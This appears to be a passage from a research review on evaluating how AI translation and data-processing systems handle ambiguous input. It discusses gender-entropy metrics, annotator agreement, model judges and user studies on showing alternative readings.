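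Removing gender associations also had mixed effects. It halved OPUS-MT's ΔH in French but changed the Russian value from −0.07 to 0.08. In Ukrainian, the altered model made the mechanic, whose gender was ambiguous, female in all 128 translations, replacing one fixed choice with another.

A good score can come from variation that has nothing to do with gender. OPUS-MT's Russian translations always used the masculine word for the mechanic, whatever the pronoun. But the finer entropy was 0.37 with "they" and averaged about 0.17 with "he" and "she", so ΔH for this sentence is about −0.77. By this measure the model handled the ambiguity well, although every user would have read about a male mechanic. Chen and colleagues, who detect ambiguity by making small edits to a question, similarly warn that sampled answers may vary because the model is unreliable, not only because the question is ambiguous.

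A model that splits evenly between male and female mechanics gets a perfect score, but it still picks the mechanic's gender for each user without saying so. On a test with 100 ambiguous sentences, it would resolve all 100 this way. A model that always found a neutral wording would carry every ambiguity forward, but its gender entropy would be 0.

An earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), set a higher standard. It said that a well-designed model should ask for clarification or give several translations instead of making a single prediction, but entropy can't measure whether a model does either.

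### Who decides what is ambiguous

People have to confirm the readings before any model takes the test. Xu and colleagues used two models as a first filter. Both had to agree that each specific request had only its intended reading, and at least one had to accept both readings of the open request. Two of the researchers then rejected 75 of the 307 sets that passed, mostly because the supposedly open wording already favoured one reading. Without this check, about a quarter of the "ambiguous" items would have been doubtful. The two researchers also decided before seeing the tested models' results, so they couldn't favour items that suited their argument.

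Annotators often disagree, and a majority vote can hide the ambiguity that the test is meant to measure. Suppose ten people read 03/04/2025, and six say 3 April and four say 4 March. The vote would record the date as 3 April and lose the other reading. Each person may have been certain, so the ambiguity may show only in their disagreement. It is better to ask annotators to list every reading they consider possible, and to recruit them from each group that might use the output.

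Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them missed a reading. If they see each other's readings and judge again, anyone who missed one will usually accept it, and the disagreements that remain are more likely to be genuine. The test can report the items they still disagree on separately instead of labeling them "ambiguous" or "clear".

How well judges agree depends a lot on what they are asked to judge. In the gender study, professional translators marked which translations had the correct gender, and their answers almost always matched the dataset's labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.93. Xu and colleagues had two models explain why other models had failed on benchmark questions. The two agreed on the cause for 53% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.44. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an open choice as the cause in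 16 cases and GPT-6 Sol did so in 35, so changing the judge can more than double the estimate of how common ambiguity is.

The near-chance results of Mo and colleagues suggest that models are poor judges of whether a source is ambiguous. A model can more safely check which readings an output contains once people have written down the possible readings of the source. Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge explanations without telling it which model had written them, and found no sign that it favoured other Claude models. A model judge might still miss the same reading as the model it is judging, so people should recheck a sample.

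When output goes into another program, the final test should be what the person or program using the result does with it. The tester can run the next step and check whether both readings are still there.

### Whether people decide better

Even if both readings reach the user, they may not help. No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions people make when an ambiguity is left in a translation, transcript, program or cleaned spreadsheet with those they make when it is silently resolved. Several studies test related questions.

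Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 people to interpret three poems. Some saw no AI interpretation, some saw one, and some could open up to three. Seeing one and being offered three both improved the quality of people's interpretations, but only seeing one increased their pleasure. Among those offered three, 42.1% viewed only one and 12.3% viewed two, so people may ignore a second reading if they have to click to see it. The result is weak evidence about ambiguous dates or doses, because poems rarely have one right answer.

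Seeing alternatives can at least make people aware of an ambiguity. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a study of a tool for querying databases, four participants said they hadn't realised their request was ambiguous until the tool showed them other interpretations.

Warnings about uncertain speech recognition have had modest effects. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 people dictate sentences and listen to a synthetic voice read back the result. People correctly judged whether there was an error 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for uncertain results, compared with 80% when it spoke at normal speed and 76% when it was always slow. The difference between 85% and 80% was not statistically significant. People knew what they had said, so the study tested whether they could spot errors, not how they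 handled ambiguity they couldn't resolve.

Hernandez, Luna and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors*, plan an experiment closer to what is missing. Participants will see a transcript alone, with alternative words, or with both alternatives and pictures. The researchers will count useful repairs (replacing a wrong word with the right one) separately from harmful changes (replacing the right word with a wrong one). They also cite a 2008 dictation study in which shading doubtful words helped people find errors only when the shading was accurate, though people tended to trust it even when it wasn't.

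In a test by Xu and colleagues with a simulated user, immediately showing the answer under each interpretation saved 35–41 user turns per 100 requests compared with asking a clarifying question. But the simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, and real people may not. The researchers list studying how analysts act on a reported choice of interpretation as a next step.

A direct experiment could borrow from two translation studies. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) had people make decisions about a translation before and after receiving feedback on its quality. *What the Harm?* (2024) had people correct the gender in translations, including some from ambiguous sources, to measure how biased output burdens its users.

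For example, participants could use a cleaned spreadsheet to schedule staff for deliveries whose original dates were ambiguous. One group's file would give a single date for each delivery without comment, another's would include notes about the ambiguity, and a third's would show both possible dates. Some participants in each group would also have a delivery log that shows the correct dates, because the benefit of leaving a date unresolved depends on what the reader can find out. The researchers would compare missed deliveries, wasted shifts and time spent.

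Each group in the experiment would have to make about 900 independent decisions to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% correct. Most of the dates should be unambiguous, and some of those should carry false warnings at the rate that real models produce them. If every warning in the experiment were right, people would trust the warnings more than they should in ordinary work.
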